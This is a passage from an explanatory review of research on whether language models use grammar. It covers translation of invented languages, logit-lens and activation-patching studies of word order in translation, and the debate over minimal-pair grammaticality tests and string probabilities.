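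The long sentences give the strongest evidence because they can have clauses inside other clauses. In a language that puts the verb last, "she thinks the man saw the jaguar" becomes "she the man the jaguar saw thinks". "Thinks" moves past a whole clause, and the words inside that clause change places too. A hierarchical rule can produce this order, which swapping neighbouring words can't. On the longest sentences, which averaged about 32 words, GPT-5 scored 54% without reordering and 57% with the verb last.

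Smaller models did much worse when they had to change the word order. With the smallest grammar, GPT-5-nano scored 89% when the order stayed the same, 12% with the verb last and 8% with the object first. Yet it produced exactly the right set of words about 80% of the time in both reordered conditions. The largest Gemma 3 model fell from 37% to zero. These models could use the grammar to find the right words but not to put them in order, much as surface imitation would predict.

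Taguchi and Sproat (2025), in *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs*, found that rare patterns did make a difference. They asked various models to rearrange English sentences to fit a set of grammatical choices, such as putting the verb first, so that "the cat caught the fish" became "caught the cat the fish". The models did notably better with choices that are common among the world's languages. The two results are compatible if the difficulty lay in understanding the instruction, because a model told to use an unusual case system has to know what that system involves, whereas a synchronous grammar spells out every rearrangement.

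Agreement seems to have caused GPT-5 far more trouble, but the evidence is questionable. In one of the invented languages, the verb "tor" becomes "torik" after "I" and "toro" after "he" or "she". With 25 rules, GPT-5 scored nearly 100% when neither language had such endings, 45% when both did, 40% when only the source language did, and 41% when only the target language did. The 40% score is odd, because a model translating into a language without endings only has to drop them. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini also scored exactly the same in this condition on each of the four smallest grammars (40.0%, 42.1%, 42.1% and 31.2%). Most likely, both models failed on the same sentences, perhaps because the grammar did not determine the translation the test required.

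When only the second language had endings, Petty and colleagues accepted any form of the verb, whether or not it matched the subject, so wrong agreement can't explain why GPT-5 scored only 41%. It scored 28% on a stricter measure that required exactly the words of the reference translation. The gap suggests that GPT-5 often chose a wrong ending, but the test needs repeating with sentences that people have checked.

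Translating into Cyrillic or Hebrew letters made a modest difference, except that GPT-5 failed on every sentence in Hebrew script with vowel marks, whatever the size of the grammar. Petty and colleagues suggest that models slip into producing character sequences that were common in their training. The zero score could also have a technical cause. Computers can store the same Hebrew letter and its marks in more than one order, so a translation that looked right could fail an exact comparison.

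Most of GPT-5's errors involved the words themselves. It chose the wrong word from the second language, left words out, or copied words from the first language without translating them. In the tests with different scripts, it also invented words. Errors in word order alone were less common.

### Rule use that breaks down under load

GPT-5's results are strong evidence against pure surface imitation. The model could not have memorised the words, the prompt contained no sentence pairs to copy, and it handled a word order that hardly any language uses as well as it handled English word order.

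*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* includes a test of whether a model could produce the right-looking output just by echoing the prompt. The researchers listed rare pairs of letters in a prompt and asked for a story. When GPT-4o (2024) had to write in ordinary English, the rare pairs made up about 0.2% of the letter pairs in its typical story. When the prompt described them as the building blocks of a new language in which to write the story, they made up about 57%. Both prompts contained the same strings, so the instruction must have made the difference. A Llama model without instruction training showed no reliable difference between the two conditions. The test measures instruction following and involves very little grammar.

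The rule use was also fragile. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2025) had already found this with a simpler task, in which models judged whether a string of symbols fitted a grammar in the prompt. It tested eight models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, on randomly generated grammars with up to a few hundred rules of each kind. Most of the models did well on small grammars, but all of them were close to guessing on the larger ones. As the problems got harder, the reasoning models often wrote less and went from working through the rules to guessing. A system that had fully mastered the procedure would follow the same one on a larger grammar, with more steps. GPT-5, a later model, did much better on a different task, so the limit has probably moved since.

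### How much do overlap scores exaggerate?

Each sentence in the synchronous grammar experiments has a known translation, so Petty and colleagues could compare overlap scores with the share of sentences translated exactly right. The table shows some results from the grammar size experiment, with all values out of 100.

| Model | Rules | Exactly right | BLEU | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
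| GPT-5 | 837 | 91 | 97 | 99 |
| GPT-5 | 8,037 | 49 | 78 | 91 |
| GPT-5-mini | 837 | 58 | 79 | 94 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4,037 | 8 | 31 | 65 |
| GPT-5-nano | 57 | 5 | 44 | 86 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 57 | 0 | 35 | 77 |

The Gemma model scored 77 on chrF++ but translated no sentences correctly. The metric tends to overstate accuracy more as the task gets harder.

This affects the studies that rely on overlap scores, which include nearly all the work on Kalamang. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 34 on chrF++ when given the whole Kalamang grammar book. In the synchronous grammar experiments, models that averaged below 50 on chrF++ for a given grammar size got at most 3% of the sentences exactly right. That percentage can't be applied to Kalamang, because with real sentences chrF++ also marks down valid paraphrases. Partial credit for wrong translations raises the score and the penalty for valid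 paraphrases lowers it, and nobody knows which effect is larger for a given language.

Overlap scores can also hide progress. With 837 rules, GPT-5 beat GPT-5-mini by only 5 points in chrF++, but it got 91% of the sentences right, while GPT-5-mini got 58%. So chrF++ could easily have missed gains in grammar on Kalamang. Exact scoring, however, treats one wrong letter the same as complete nonsense, so the two kinds of score are more informative together than either is alone.

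### Applying a rule and having learned one

Marmonier and colleagues take the term "explicit learning" from research on second languages, where it means learning from stated rules. Someone who studied French at school may be able to recite the plural rule for nouns ending in "-al" and still say "chevals" in conversation, while a native speaker says "chevaux" without needing the rule. The invented-language experiments test whether models can apply stated rules, while most of the debate about language models is about whether they have the native speaker's kind of knowledge.

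GPT-5 is trained to reason before it answers, and Petty and colleagues allowed the models to write down intermediate steps. GPT-5 could have looked up each grammar rule in turn and assembled the result. That takes real command of structure, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 uses similar rules when it writes English without being given any.

Failures are just as hard to interpret. GPT-4o-mini scored zero on participle agreement in disguised French, but it very probably gets most of the same agreements right when it writes ordinary French. Neither group of researchers tested people, and few people could apply an 8,000-rule grammar without mistakes, even if it described their own language.

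Training a model on sentences alone is closer to the way it learned English. Jeong and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family on sentence pairs in eight existing invented languages, and its translations improved in all of them. It started well and improved steadily in languages with borrowed vocabulary, but in those with made-up vocabulary, such as Klingon, its scores stayed low for roughly the first 16,000 tokens of training and then rose steeply. However, they measured the improvement only with chrF++, which cannot distinguish learning Klingon words from learning Klingon grammar.

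## What happens inside a model when it translates?

A model that translates an invented language can use the rules in its prompt. When it translates from English into French, the prompt contains no such rules, and a correct translation does not show how the model produced it. Researchers can study the process more directly in open models, whose parameters anyone can download. They record the model's internal state while it translates, then change that state and see how this affects the output.

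### A provisional next word at every layer

Suppose a prompt contains the English sentence "I saw the green car" and the start of its French translation, "J'ai vu la". The next word should be "voiture" (car), because the adjective "verte" (green) comes after the noun in French.

A transformer computes the next word in a series of layers. Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers. For each token in the prompt, the model keeps a long list of numbers called activations. Each layer uses the activations of that token and the tokens before it to compute an adjustment, which it adds to the list. After the last layer, a final step converts the activations of the last token, here "la", into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

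The logit lens method applies this final step early. For example, a researcher can take the activations of "la" after layer 20 and convert them into probabilities as if layer 20 were the last. The most probable word is the model's provisional next word at that layer.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the lens to Llama 2, a 2023 model. One prompt asked for the Chinese translation of the French word "fleur" (flower) and contained no English. The model gave the correct Chinese character, but its provisional word in the middle layers was the English "flower". In the largest version of Llama 2, which has 80 layers, the first 40 or so gave no sensible word. English words then ranked highest until about layer 70, and Chinese words ranked highest only in the last ten layers.

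Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers of Llama 2 represent concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because about 90% of the training text was English. They reject the idea that the model translates into English first and then into Chinese, since much of what the activations contained in those layers had no bearing on the next word in any language.

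Models seem to process grammatical words differently from nouns and verbs. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, had four larger models from 2024 write sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and used the lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the model's layers. English equivalents often appeared for nouns and verbs, but in Llama 3.1 and Aya 23 they seldom appeared for articles and prepositions. When the models wrote Mandarin, English equivalents appeared for 71% of the words in Gemma 2, the least multilingual of the four, and 41% in Aya 23, whose training covered 23 languages.

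The lens shows only the part of the internal state that already resembles a next word, not what the later layers do with the rest. Researchers have to change a part of the state to find out what it controls.

### Changing the language without changing the concept

Researchers can also study translation with activation patching, the technique Millière proposes for testing subject–verb agreement. They choose two prompts that differ in a known way, run the model on the first and save its activations. They then run it on the second, replace the last token's activations at a single layer with the saved ones, and see which next word the model predicts. Repeating this for each layer shows at which layers the prediction changes.

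In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) copied activations from one translation prompt into another in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, numbered from 0. The first prompt asked for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the second asked for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". When they copied activations at layer 11 or earlier, the model still gave the Chinese word for "lemon". From layer 12 to about layer 16, it gave "limone", the Italian word for "lemon". At later layers, it gave "libro", the Italian word for "book".

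An early patch has no effect because the last token's activations don't yet contain anything about the answer. The later layers fill that in from the rest of the prompt, where the concept is still lemon and the output language is still Chinese. By layer 12 the activations evidently specify Italian, and the later layers keep that language but still take the concept from the lemon prompt. A few layers later, the activations specify the concept too.

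This order of events doesn't prove that the concept is independent of language, because the model could represent the German "book" and the Spanish "book" differently and use a separate procedure for each pair of languages. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for "book" from prompts in several languages and put the average into the lemon prompt. If each language had its own version of the concept, the average should have been a useless mixture. Instead, the model was more likely to produce the correct Chinese word with the average than with the activations from a single prompt. The result held in several other models, including Llama 3 8B.

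All of these prompts asked for single, simple words. They can't show anything about grammar, because translating "lemon" doesn't require the model to put words in order.

### Word order before language

*Separating Syntax from Language* (September 2026), by researchers at four German institutions, extended the method to short phrases. It tested Llama 3 8B, trained mostly on English text; mGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on a balanced mix of languages; and Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model whose developer has not disclosed its language mix. All three date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are already out of date as a description of leading models.

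They built three sets of test sentences, each for one difference in word order:

- **Adjective and noun** (197 phrases). Chinese, Dutch, English, German and Russian put the adjective first, as in "the heavy bag". French, Italian and Vietnamese put the noun first.
- **Verb and object** (154 sentences). Chinese, English and Russian put the verb first, as in "the woman closes the window". In Japanese and Turkish, the window comes before "closes".
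- **Modal verb and main verb** (31 sentences). Chinese, English and German put the modal first, as in "the teacher has to sleep". In Turkish, "sleep" comes before "has to".

DeepL translated the English sentences, and the researchers checked the word order by hand. Each prompt began with one worked example.

In their main example, the French prompt is the one about the green car, which ends "J'ai vu la". The Dutch prompt gives the English sentence "I saw the red chair" and ends "Ik zag de". Dutch puts the adjective first, so its next word is "rode" (red). The prompts differ in language, word order and concept, so eight different next words are possible after a patch:

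| Next word | Language | Word order | Concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| voiture (car) | French | Noun first | Green car |
| verte (green) | French | Adjective first | Green car |
| chaise (chair) | French | Noun first | Red chair |
| rouge (red) | French | Adjective first | Red chair |
| auto (car) | Dutch | Noun first | Green car |
| groene (green) | Dutch | Adjective first | Green car |
| stoel (chair) | Dutch | Noun first | Red chair |
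| rode (red) | Dutch | Adjective first | Red chair |

The researchers copied activations from the Dutch prompt into the French one in Llama 3 8B. Patches in the early layers left the answer as "voiture" (French for "car"). From layer 14 the most probable word was "verte" (French for "green"), from layer 17 it was "groene" (Dutch for "green"), and from layer 19 it was "rode" (Dutch for "red"). As the patch moved to later layers, it carried over the Dutch word order, then also the Dutch language, and finally also the red chair.

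Layer 14 is the important stage for grammar. The model is still writing French and still describing a green car, but it starts the phrase with the adjective, as Dutch does. "J'ai vu la verte voiture" is the same kind of mistake as "la rouge maison".

This is hard to explain if the model translates word by word, because such a system would take its word order from the English sentence and have no setting for French order that a patch could change. A system that had stored "green car" and "voiture verte" as a matched pair would also have no separate setting, because the order would be part of the stored phrase.

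The logit lens gave similar evidence in Llama 3 and Aya Expanse. When the models translated "the red apple" from German into French, the provisional word in the middle layers was the English "apple". When they translated it from French into German, the word was "red". So the English-like words in the middle layers were already in the order of the target language. A model that first composed an English phrase would have put "red" first in both cases.

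The lens found no English words in mGPT, possibly because the model was trained on a balanced mix of languages. But *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens failed to give plausible predictions for two other models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Its failure to find English in mGPT is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use English internally.

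### How consistent is the order?

The researchers repeated the patching across many combinations of languages. For each model and each set of sentences, they recorded how much a patch raised the probability of three kinds of next word and the layer where the rise was largest. The table gives the average rise in percentage points.

| Test | Model | New order only | New order and language | New order, language and concept |
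|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective and noun | mGPT | 2 (layer 7) | 12 (layer 12) | 23 (layer 19) |
| Adjective and noun | Aya Expanse | 10 (layer 11) | 52 (layer 19) | 65 (layer 31) |
| Adjective and noun | Llama 3 | 9 (layer 14) | 21 (layer 16) | 55 (layer 25) |
| Verb and object | mGPT | 0 (layer 7) | 4 (layer 12) | 9 (layer 19) |
| Verb and object | Aya Expanse | 7 (layer 15) | 27 (layer 16) | 41 (layer 29) |
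| Verb and object | Llama 3 | 8 (layer 14) | 11 (layer 14) | 31 (layer 27) |
| Modal verb | mGPT | 0 (layer 7) | 7 (layer 12) | 35 (layer 23) |
| Modal verb | Aya Expanse | 6 (layer 18) | 37 (layer 19) | 63 (layer 29) |
| Modal verb | Llama 3 | 5 (layer 15) | 19 (layer 16) | 57 (layer 31) |

In eight of the nine rows, word order peaks first, then language, then concept. The exception is Llama 3 on verbs and objects, where word order and language peak at the same layer.

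The count of eight out of nine overstates the support for the first step, from order to language. Two of the eight are mGPT results in which the order-only rise rounds to zero, so the layer where it peaks means little. Even in Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, the rise is only 5 to 10 points. With French and Dutch in Aya Expanse, "verte" never became likely, and order and language appeared to switch together at layer 15. With the modal verbs, patching worked in only one direction. Patching the Turkish order into a translation into English or Chinese raised the probability of the order-only word by 10 points in Llama 3 and 12 in Aya Expanse. Patching the opposite order into a Turkish translation raised it by no more than 1 point in any model.

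The averages also leave out the next words that would become more likely if the model settled on the language before the word order, such as "auto", a Dutch noun where Dutch needs an adjective. The evidence that concepts come last is much firmer and matches the earlier result for single words.

### Attention heads that respond to word order

The researchers then looked for the part of the model responsible. Each layer of a transformer contains a number of attention heads, small components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. In each model they took the layer where word order seemed to switch (layer 14 in Llama 3, 15 in Aya Expanse and 11 in mGPT) and patched its heads one at a time. They compared each head with the average for its layer:

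R = (probability of the word after patching this head) / (average probability of the word after patching each head in the layer)

One attention head in Llama 3 and one in Aya Expanse stood out. Patching either made words in the new order up to about three to five times as probable as the average patch did. In mGPT the effect was weaker and spread over several heads. The strongest of these (R ≈ 1.44) also affected the language.

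To test whether such a head carries information about word order or only identifies the language, the researchers replaced its output during translation into French with its average output during translation into another language. Vietnamese has the same adjective order as French, and German has the opposite order. If the head only identifies the language, both replacements should push the model away from French. The average from a language with the same order changed little, while the average from a language with a different order changed how strongly the model favored the noun over the adjective. Neither replacement made the model noticeably more likely to switch languages.

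The head test also answers a possible objection to the "verte" example. The adjective tests only patched an adjective-first language into a noun-first one, so the patch might have erased the French order and left the model to follow the English sentence. But the head test affected translations from English into Dutch too, where the adjective order is the same and falling back on the English order would have made no difference.

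The effects were small, as one would expect from changing a single head. They were weaker in Aya Expanse, and absent in both larger models when translating into German, which the researchers could not explain. The heads' outputs also did not look alike for languages with the same word order, so the heads do not encode a simple "noun first" signal common to French, Italian and Vietnamese.

### What the sentences leave untested

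The French phrases in these tests contain only adjectives that follow the noun, so the target language fully determines the word order. The noun-first order could therefore be just one part of the model's representation of French, a part that appears a few layers before the rest. Adjectives such as "grande", which comes before the noun, would separate word order from language, because "la grande maison" and "la maison rouge" are both French. A model that knows French word order needs to choose it based on the adjective as well as the language.

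The tests also check only one word. After "J'ai vu la", a model only has to rank a noun above an adjective, and the linear rule "put the noun straight after the article" would give the right answer for every phrase in the French set. Longer phrases, such as "the completely red house", would better test whether the model moves whole phrases.

The phrases were short and built from templates. The researchers also tried 27 natural sentences in English, French and German. Llama 3 no longer showed separate stages, and order and language peaked together at layer 14. The researchers count mGPT as fitting the pattern, but in that model the patch lowered the probability of the order-only word by up to 4 points. Only Aya Expanse clearly followed the pattern. The researchers say the sample is too small to draw conclusions from.

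Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that a patching result applies only to the difference between the two prompts and to prompts like those tested. They also warn that some models have backup heads, which take over when a researcher disables another head, so an important head can look unimportant. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one component at a time generally can't establish whether that component's effect would stay the same if another component changed. When they checked this for one pair of heads in GPT-2, the effect changed by less than 3% in the typical run, so the problem isn't always serious. The word-order study patched one layer or one head at a time and did not check for this.

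Word order is also only one part of grammar. The French prompt supplies the article "la", so the model never has to work out the gender of "voiture". The researchers did not test case endings or agreement between distant words, which they note may depend on different mechanisms.

### Whole sentences and newer models

In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) patched models as they translated whole sentences between English and ten other languages. The models included 2025 versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen3. Each prompt contained five example translations and no instructions, so the model had to infer the task. One altered prompt hid the target language by giving correct translations into a mixture of languages. Another hid the fact that the task was translation by pairing each example sentence with an unrelated sentence in the target language.

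Fewer than 1% of the attention heads did much to restore the correct output, and the heads that restored the language were mostly different from those that restored the meaning. The researchers gave a model a sentence with no examples or instructions, and added the average outputs of about 1% of the heads from each group. The model translated about as well as it did when they told it to translate. When they disabled 1% of the language heads in a Gemma 3 model, its translations from English mixed several languages in one sentence.

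The outputs of the meaning heads also carried over from one pair of languages to another, except for pairs with Wolof, which the model translated badly. This agrees with Dumas and colleagues' finding that concepts are largely independent of language. But Lasnier and colleagues did not separate a language's word order from its vocabulary, so their results can't confirm that newer models settle the order first.

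Brinton and colleagues also found shared parts in the two 2024 models they studied. Some attention heads were among the 20 most influential in all 56 translation directions between eight languages. Disabling the ten heads that contributed most to correct translation lowered BLEU about twice as much as disabling random heads from the same layers.

In a separate experiment, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B further on Xhosa, a language of southern Africa. One copy received matched pairs of English and Xhosa sentences, and the other received ordinary text, mostly Xhosa, with no translations. The BLEU score for translation from Xhosa into English rose from 16.8 to 24.9 with the pairs and to 24.8 without them. A smaller model gained 73% as much without the pairs as with them. So at this stage of training, most of the improvement did not depend on memorising matched translations, although the original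 training text may have contained some matched translations.

Disabling the ten translation heads also made the models worse at answering general knowledge questions. It had a smaller effect on their preference for the grammatical sentence in minimal pairs, so that preference probably depends more on other parts of the model.

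## Can models tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones?

Researchers most often test a model's grammar by checking whether it prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. They either compare the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences or ask the model to judge them. The two can give very different results, and much of the argument over whether models know grammar is about which method to trust.

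### Two ways to run the same test

To compare string probabilities, a researcher runs the model on both sentences of a minimal pair, such as "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" and "The key to the cabinets are rusty", and checks which is more probable. The model doesn't have to write anything. In slides for a talk, Futrell (2026) reports that the grammatical sentence is about 3.25 times as probable as the other. This ratio probably comes from GPT-2 (2019), like the other probabilities on the slides. Most benchmarks would count the result as a correct answer, even if the ratio were only 1.01.

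For a prompted judgement, a researcher might ask "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" and add "The key to the cabinets are rusty". The correct answer is no. Alternatively, the researcher shows a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, labelled A and B, and asks which is more acceptable. Either way, the model has to interpret "grammatical" correctly and follow the instruction. It may also answer "yes" or "A" too often, whatever the sentences are. To offset a preference for A, careful researchers show each pair in both orders and average the results.

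Researchers often cannot choose their method freely. Companies that sell the strongest models give outsiders little access to the probabilities, so studies of those models mostly prompt them for judgements. Studies that use string probabilities mostly test smaller open models. A difference between two studies may therefore come from the models as easily as from the methods.

### BLiMP and its successors

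The standard English collection is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which Alex Warstadt and colleagues published in 2020. It has 67 types of contrast with about 1,000 pairs each. One type pairs "Many boys will embarrass what patient?" with "What will many boys embarrass patient?" English speakers can use the first to check that they heard correctly, but the second is ungrammatical because it moves "what" to the front and leaves "patient" behind. A program generated the pairs from templates, so the error in each pair is well controlled, but many of the sentences are strange in meaning.

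Hu and colleagues reported in January 2026 that GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B (2024) gave the higher probability to the grammatical sentence in about 80% of pairs on standard tests. In *Explain-then-Process* (2025), Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) to choose between the two sentences. It was close to perfect on many BLiMP types, so they selected the harder types to study.

Researchers have since built similar collections for other languages. SLING covers 38 types of contrast in Chinese and RuBLiMP covers 45 in Russian, and both take their sentences from real text instead of templates. Others include BLiMP-NL for Dutch, ZhoBLiMP for Chinese (35,400 pairs), the Quebec French set, and MultiBLiMP (2025), which covers many languages.

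### The dispute over "yes"

In 2023, Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada asked three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and early ChatGPT generation whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct. They reported low accuracy, answers that changed when they repeated the question, and a tendency to say yes. They concluded that the models could not tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

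Hu, Levy and three co-authors disputed this in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024). They compared the probabilities that models assigned to the two sentences in each minimal pair, rather than asking for judgements, which Hu and Levy had argued in 2023 can underestimate what a model knows. Models tended to assign the higher probability to the sentence that people rated as more acceptable.

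Leivada, Dentella and Günther replied that this comparison was unfair, because people can notice that a sentence is wrong without seeing a second version of it. If probability reveals grammaticality, they argued, there should be a threshold that separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu and colleagues answered that a fair test has to suit the system being tested, just as nobody should judge a squirrel's intelligence by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube.

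A model can be biased towards answering "yes" and still distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Suppose a model accepts 95% of grammatical sentences and 60% of ungrammatical ones (invented figures). Its accuracy on a balanced test is only 67.5%, and it accepts most of the errors, but it is clearly responding to the difference. A lenient teacher could get the same score. Showing the model a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence side by side removes this bias, which is a good reason to do so even if people don't need the comparison.

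The 2023 models are out of date, but newer ones show the same bias. Most errors on the M-GATE benchmark in 2026 also came from accepting ungrammatical sentences. This leniency can't explain every error, however. GPT-5 (2025) got only 61% of the Luxembourgish pairs right, even though a tendency to accept sentences doesn't help a model that must choose one of two.

### What goes into a sentence's probability

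Hu and colleagues set out to explain why the threshold that Leivada and colleagues asked for doesn't exist. They treat a sentence as the product of two steps. A writer has a message to convey, then either words it grammatically or makes a slip. The probability of a string s is a sum over all the messages m that could lie behind it and over both possibilities:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

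Here g is 1 if the wording follows the grammar and 0 if it contains an error. To simplify, they assume that each message has exactly one correct wording and that writers make errors at a small rate ε, which is about the same for every message.

A grammatical sentence gets nearly all of its probability from its own message:

P(grammatical) ≈ (1 − ε) × P(m)

An ungrammatical sentence has no message of its own. It gets its probability from writers who meant a neighbouring grammatical sentence, with message m′, and made one of K possible slips:

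P(ungrammatical) ≈ (ε / K) × P(m′)

If the two sentences form a good minimal pair, they go back to the same message. P(m) and P(m′) are then equal and cancel out of the ratio:

P(grammatical) / P(ungrammatical) ≈ K × (1 − ε) / ε

If the chance of a grammatical slip (ε) is 1% and there are 10 equally likely slips (invented figures), the grammatical sentence is 990 times as probable as the same sentence with one particular slip. This ratio doesn't depend on what the sentence is about.

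When two sentences carry different messages, the probabilities of those messages can easily outweigh the grammar. In an example from Hu and colleagues, GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", although only the second is grammatical. Suppose people write about one moon emerging 5,000 times as often as about several. With the same invented figures for slips, "The moon emerge" gets 0.001 of the probability of the one-moon message. "The moons emerge" gets 0.99 of the probability of the several-moons message, which is about 0.0002 of the probability of the one-moon message. The ungrammatical sentence is then five times as probable, even if the model has learned English agreement.

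This pair also shows that changing a single word isn't enough to make a test fair. Hu and colleagues list it among the minimal pairs in their example, but it hardly meets their condition that the ungrammatical sentence should convey the same message as the grammatical one. Futrell's pair has a milder version of the problem. "The key to the cabinets are rusty" could come from a writer who had several keys in mind and dropped an "s", or from one who had a single key in mind and chose the wrong verb. Changing the verb instead of the noun, as in "The key to the cabinets is/are rusty", keeps both sentences about one key.

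### Length and rare words

Length and word frequency also affect string probability. Each additional word multiplies the probability by a number below 1, and a rare word multiplies it by a very small one. A long, unusual sentence therefore has a low probability even if it is grammatical.

A striking example comes from a 2025 essay by Roger Levy, Yoon Kim and Danny Fox, as quoted by Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*. The two sentences are:

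1. "The key to the cabinets are on the table." (ungrammatical)
2. An 18-word sentence that begins "The key to the cabinets was so thoroughly rusted" and goes on to say that the key wouldn't go into the keyhole. (grammatical)

Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 gives the second sentence 146 trillion times the probability of the first, but the order is almost certainly reversed. They cite the figure to show that an ungrammatical sentence can be more probable than a grammatical one, which requires the first sentence to be more probable.

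The arithmetic also suggests that the first sentence is the more probable one. Both sentences begin with "The key to the cabinets", so the ratio of their probabilities depends only on the words that follow, four fairly ordinary ones in the first sentence and thirteen in the second. A ratio of 146 trillion is about 2⁴⁷, so the nine extra words would have to halve the probability 47 times in total, or about five times each, which is believable for English prose. The second sentence could be more probable by that margin only if "are on the table" were an extraordinarily unlikely way to continue.

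The sentences in a minimal pair have the same length and nearly the same words, so these effects mostly cancel too. Reversing a sentence also keeps its length and words. Futrell tried this with "Flavorless sour thoughts dream angrily", a new version of Chomsky's example about green ideas, since GPT-2 has probably read the original. GPT-2 gave the sentence a probability of about 2⁻⁹⁰ and its reverse about 2⁻⁹³, so the grammatical order was about eight times as probable. The effects never cancel perfectly, because "is" and "are" are not equally common and some mistakes are more common than others. Writers often make a verb agree with a nearby noun, so a model trained on their text should penalise "the key to the cabinets are" less than a rarer mistake.

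### Testing the explanation

Hu and colleagues checked three predictions of their account on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese.

The first prediction was that the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair should rise and fall together, because both depend on the same message. They did, but this is weak support, since two sentences that share nearly all their words will have similar probabilities under almost any model.

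The second prediction was that the gap in probability between the two sentences in a pair should match the gap in how acceptable people find them. It did in both languages. In English, the match weakened as the two sentences differed more in meaning, as the account predicts. The Chinese data showed no clear trend, possibly because there were only 213 pairs or because the software for measuring similarity of meaning was poorer.

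The third prediction was the one in dispute. If researchers mix all the sentences together, probability should be poor at separating the grammatical ones from the ungrammatical ones. To measure this, Hu and colleagues used a score called AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B never scored above 0.75. Correcting for length and word frequency helped only somewhat. One such correction subtracts the log probability of each word on its own and divides by the number of words N:

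score = (log P(s) − Σ log P(w)) / N

This removes much of the effect of long sentences and rare words, but a strange message is still strange.

No threshold on raw probability can separate all grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. A language model assigns some probability to every string, including ungrammatical ones, and grammatical sentences can be arbitrarily long. So for any ungrammatical sentence, there are infinitely many longer grammatical ones with a lower probability.

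Hu and colleagues are puzzled that the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlap so much when models almost never write ungrammatical ones. Part of the answer may be that when a model writes, the alternative to an ungrammatical sentence is a correct wording of the same message, which is nearly always more probable. Researchers who pool sentences also compare different messages, and an ungrammatical sentence with a common message can be as probable as a grammatical sentence with a rare one.

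The argument justifies the use of minimal pairs and means that the lack of a probability threshold between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences isn't evidence against models. It doesn't show that a model that passes minimal-pair tests has a grammar in the linguist's sense. A person can tell whether a single odd sentence is odd in form or in content, and string probability can't do that. Wang and colleagues found that probes on models' activations separate the two better, so a model may contain this information even if its probabilities don't reflect it.

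### Cold water and cold laptops

Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, pressed this point with an experiment. They took 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", and changed the ending in four ways:

| Change | Ending | Predicted fall in probability, if it tracks grammar |
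|---|---|---|
| Less common, but normal | "cold beer" | Smallest |
| Odd thing to want | "cold tears" | Small |
| Meaning makes no sense | "cold laptops" | Medium |
| Ungrammatical | "water cold" | Largest |

They measured the change in eight open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, including versions of Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and Olmo. Sentences like the one about tears were about as improbable as the ungrammatical ones, and those like the one about laptops were consistently more improbable. Leivada and colleagues compare inferring bad grammar from low probability to guessing what is wrong with a dish from a diner's grimace. The dish may have too much salt, but the diner could also be reacting to the oregano.

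They are right that low probability alone can't show that a sentence is ungrammatical. But Hu and colleagues' account predicts the same result, because "cold laptops" changes the message and "water cold" doesn't. The experiment doesn't show whether probability can separate two sentences with the same words and message, which is what a minimal pair tests. It also tested only one kind of grammatical error, a reversal of the last two words.

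Probability isn't a reliable measure of whether a sentence makes sense, either. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) found conditions in which Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral NeMo (all 2024) did worse than guessing at telling impossible events from unlikely ones. The models assigned a higher probability to "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" than to the same sentence ending in "explorer". The association between brakes and cars evidently affected the probabilities more than the fact that a brake can't issue a ticket. Word associations could also distort the results of a grammar test whose two sentences use different nouns.

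### Invented verbs and missing verbs

The tests behind Murphy and colleagues' commentary in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* used prompted judgements. *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT* (Murphy, Leivada and colleagues, December 2025) reports on 26 prompts, each run three times on o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025.

The model handled "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs", which means that dogs followed by other dogs follow dogs. The researchers then replaced "dog" with an invented word, "glart", which could mean either a group of alien creatures or the action of pleasing. They added an extra "glarts" at the end, which left a noun with no role in the sentence, but the model called the result grammatical. It also accepted a version with three more "glarts", and drew a diagram of its structure that didn't match the words.

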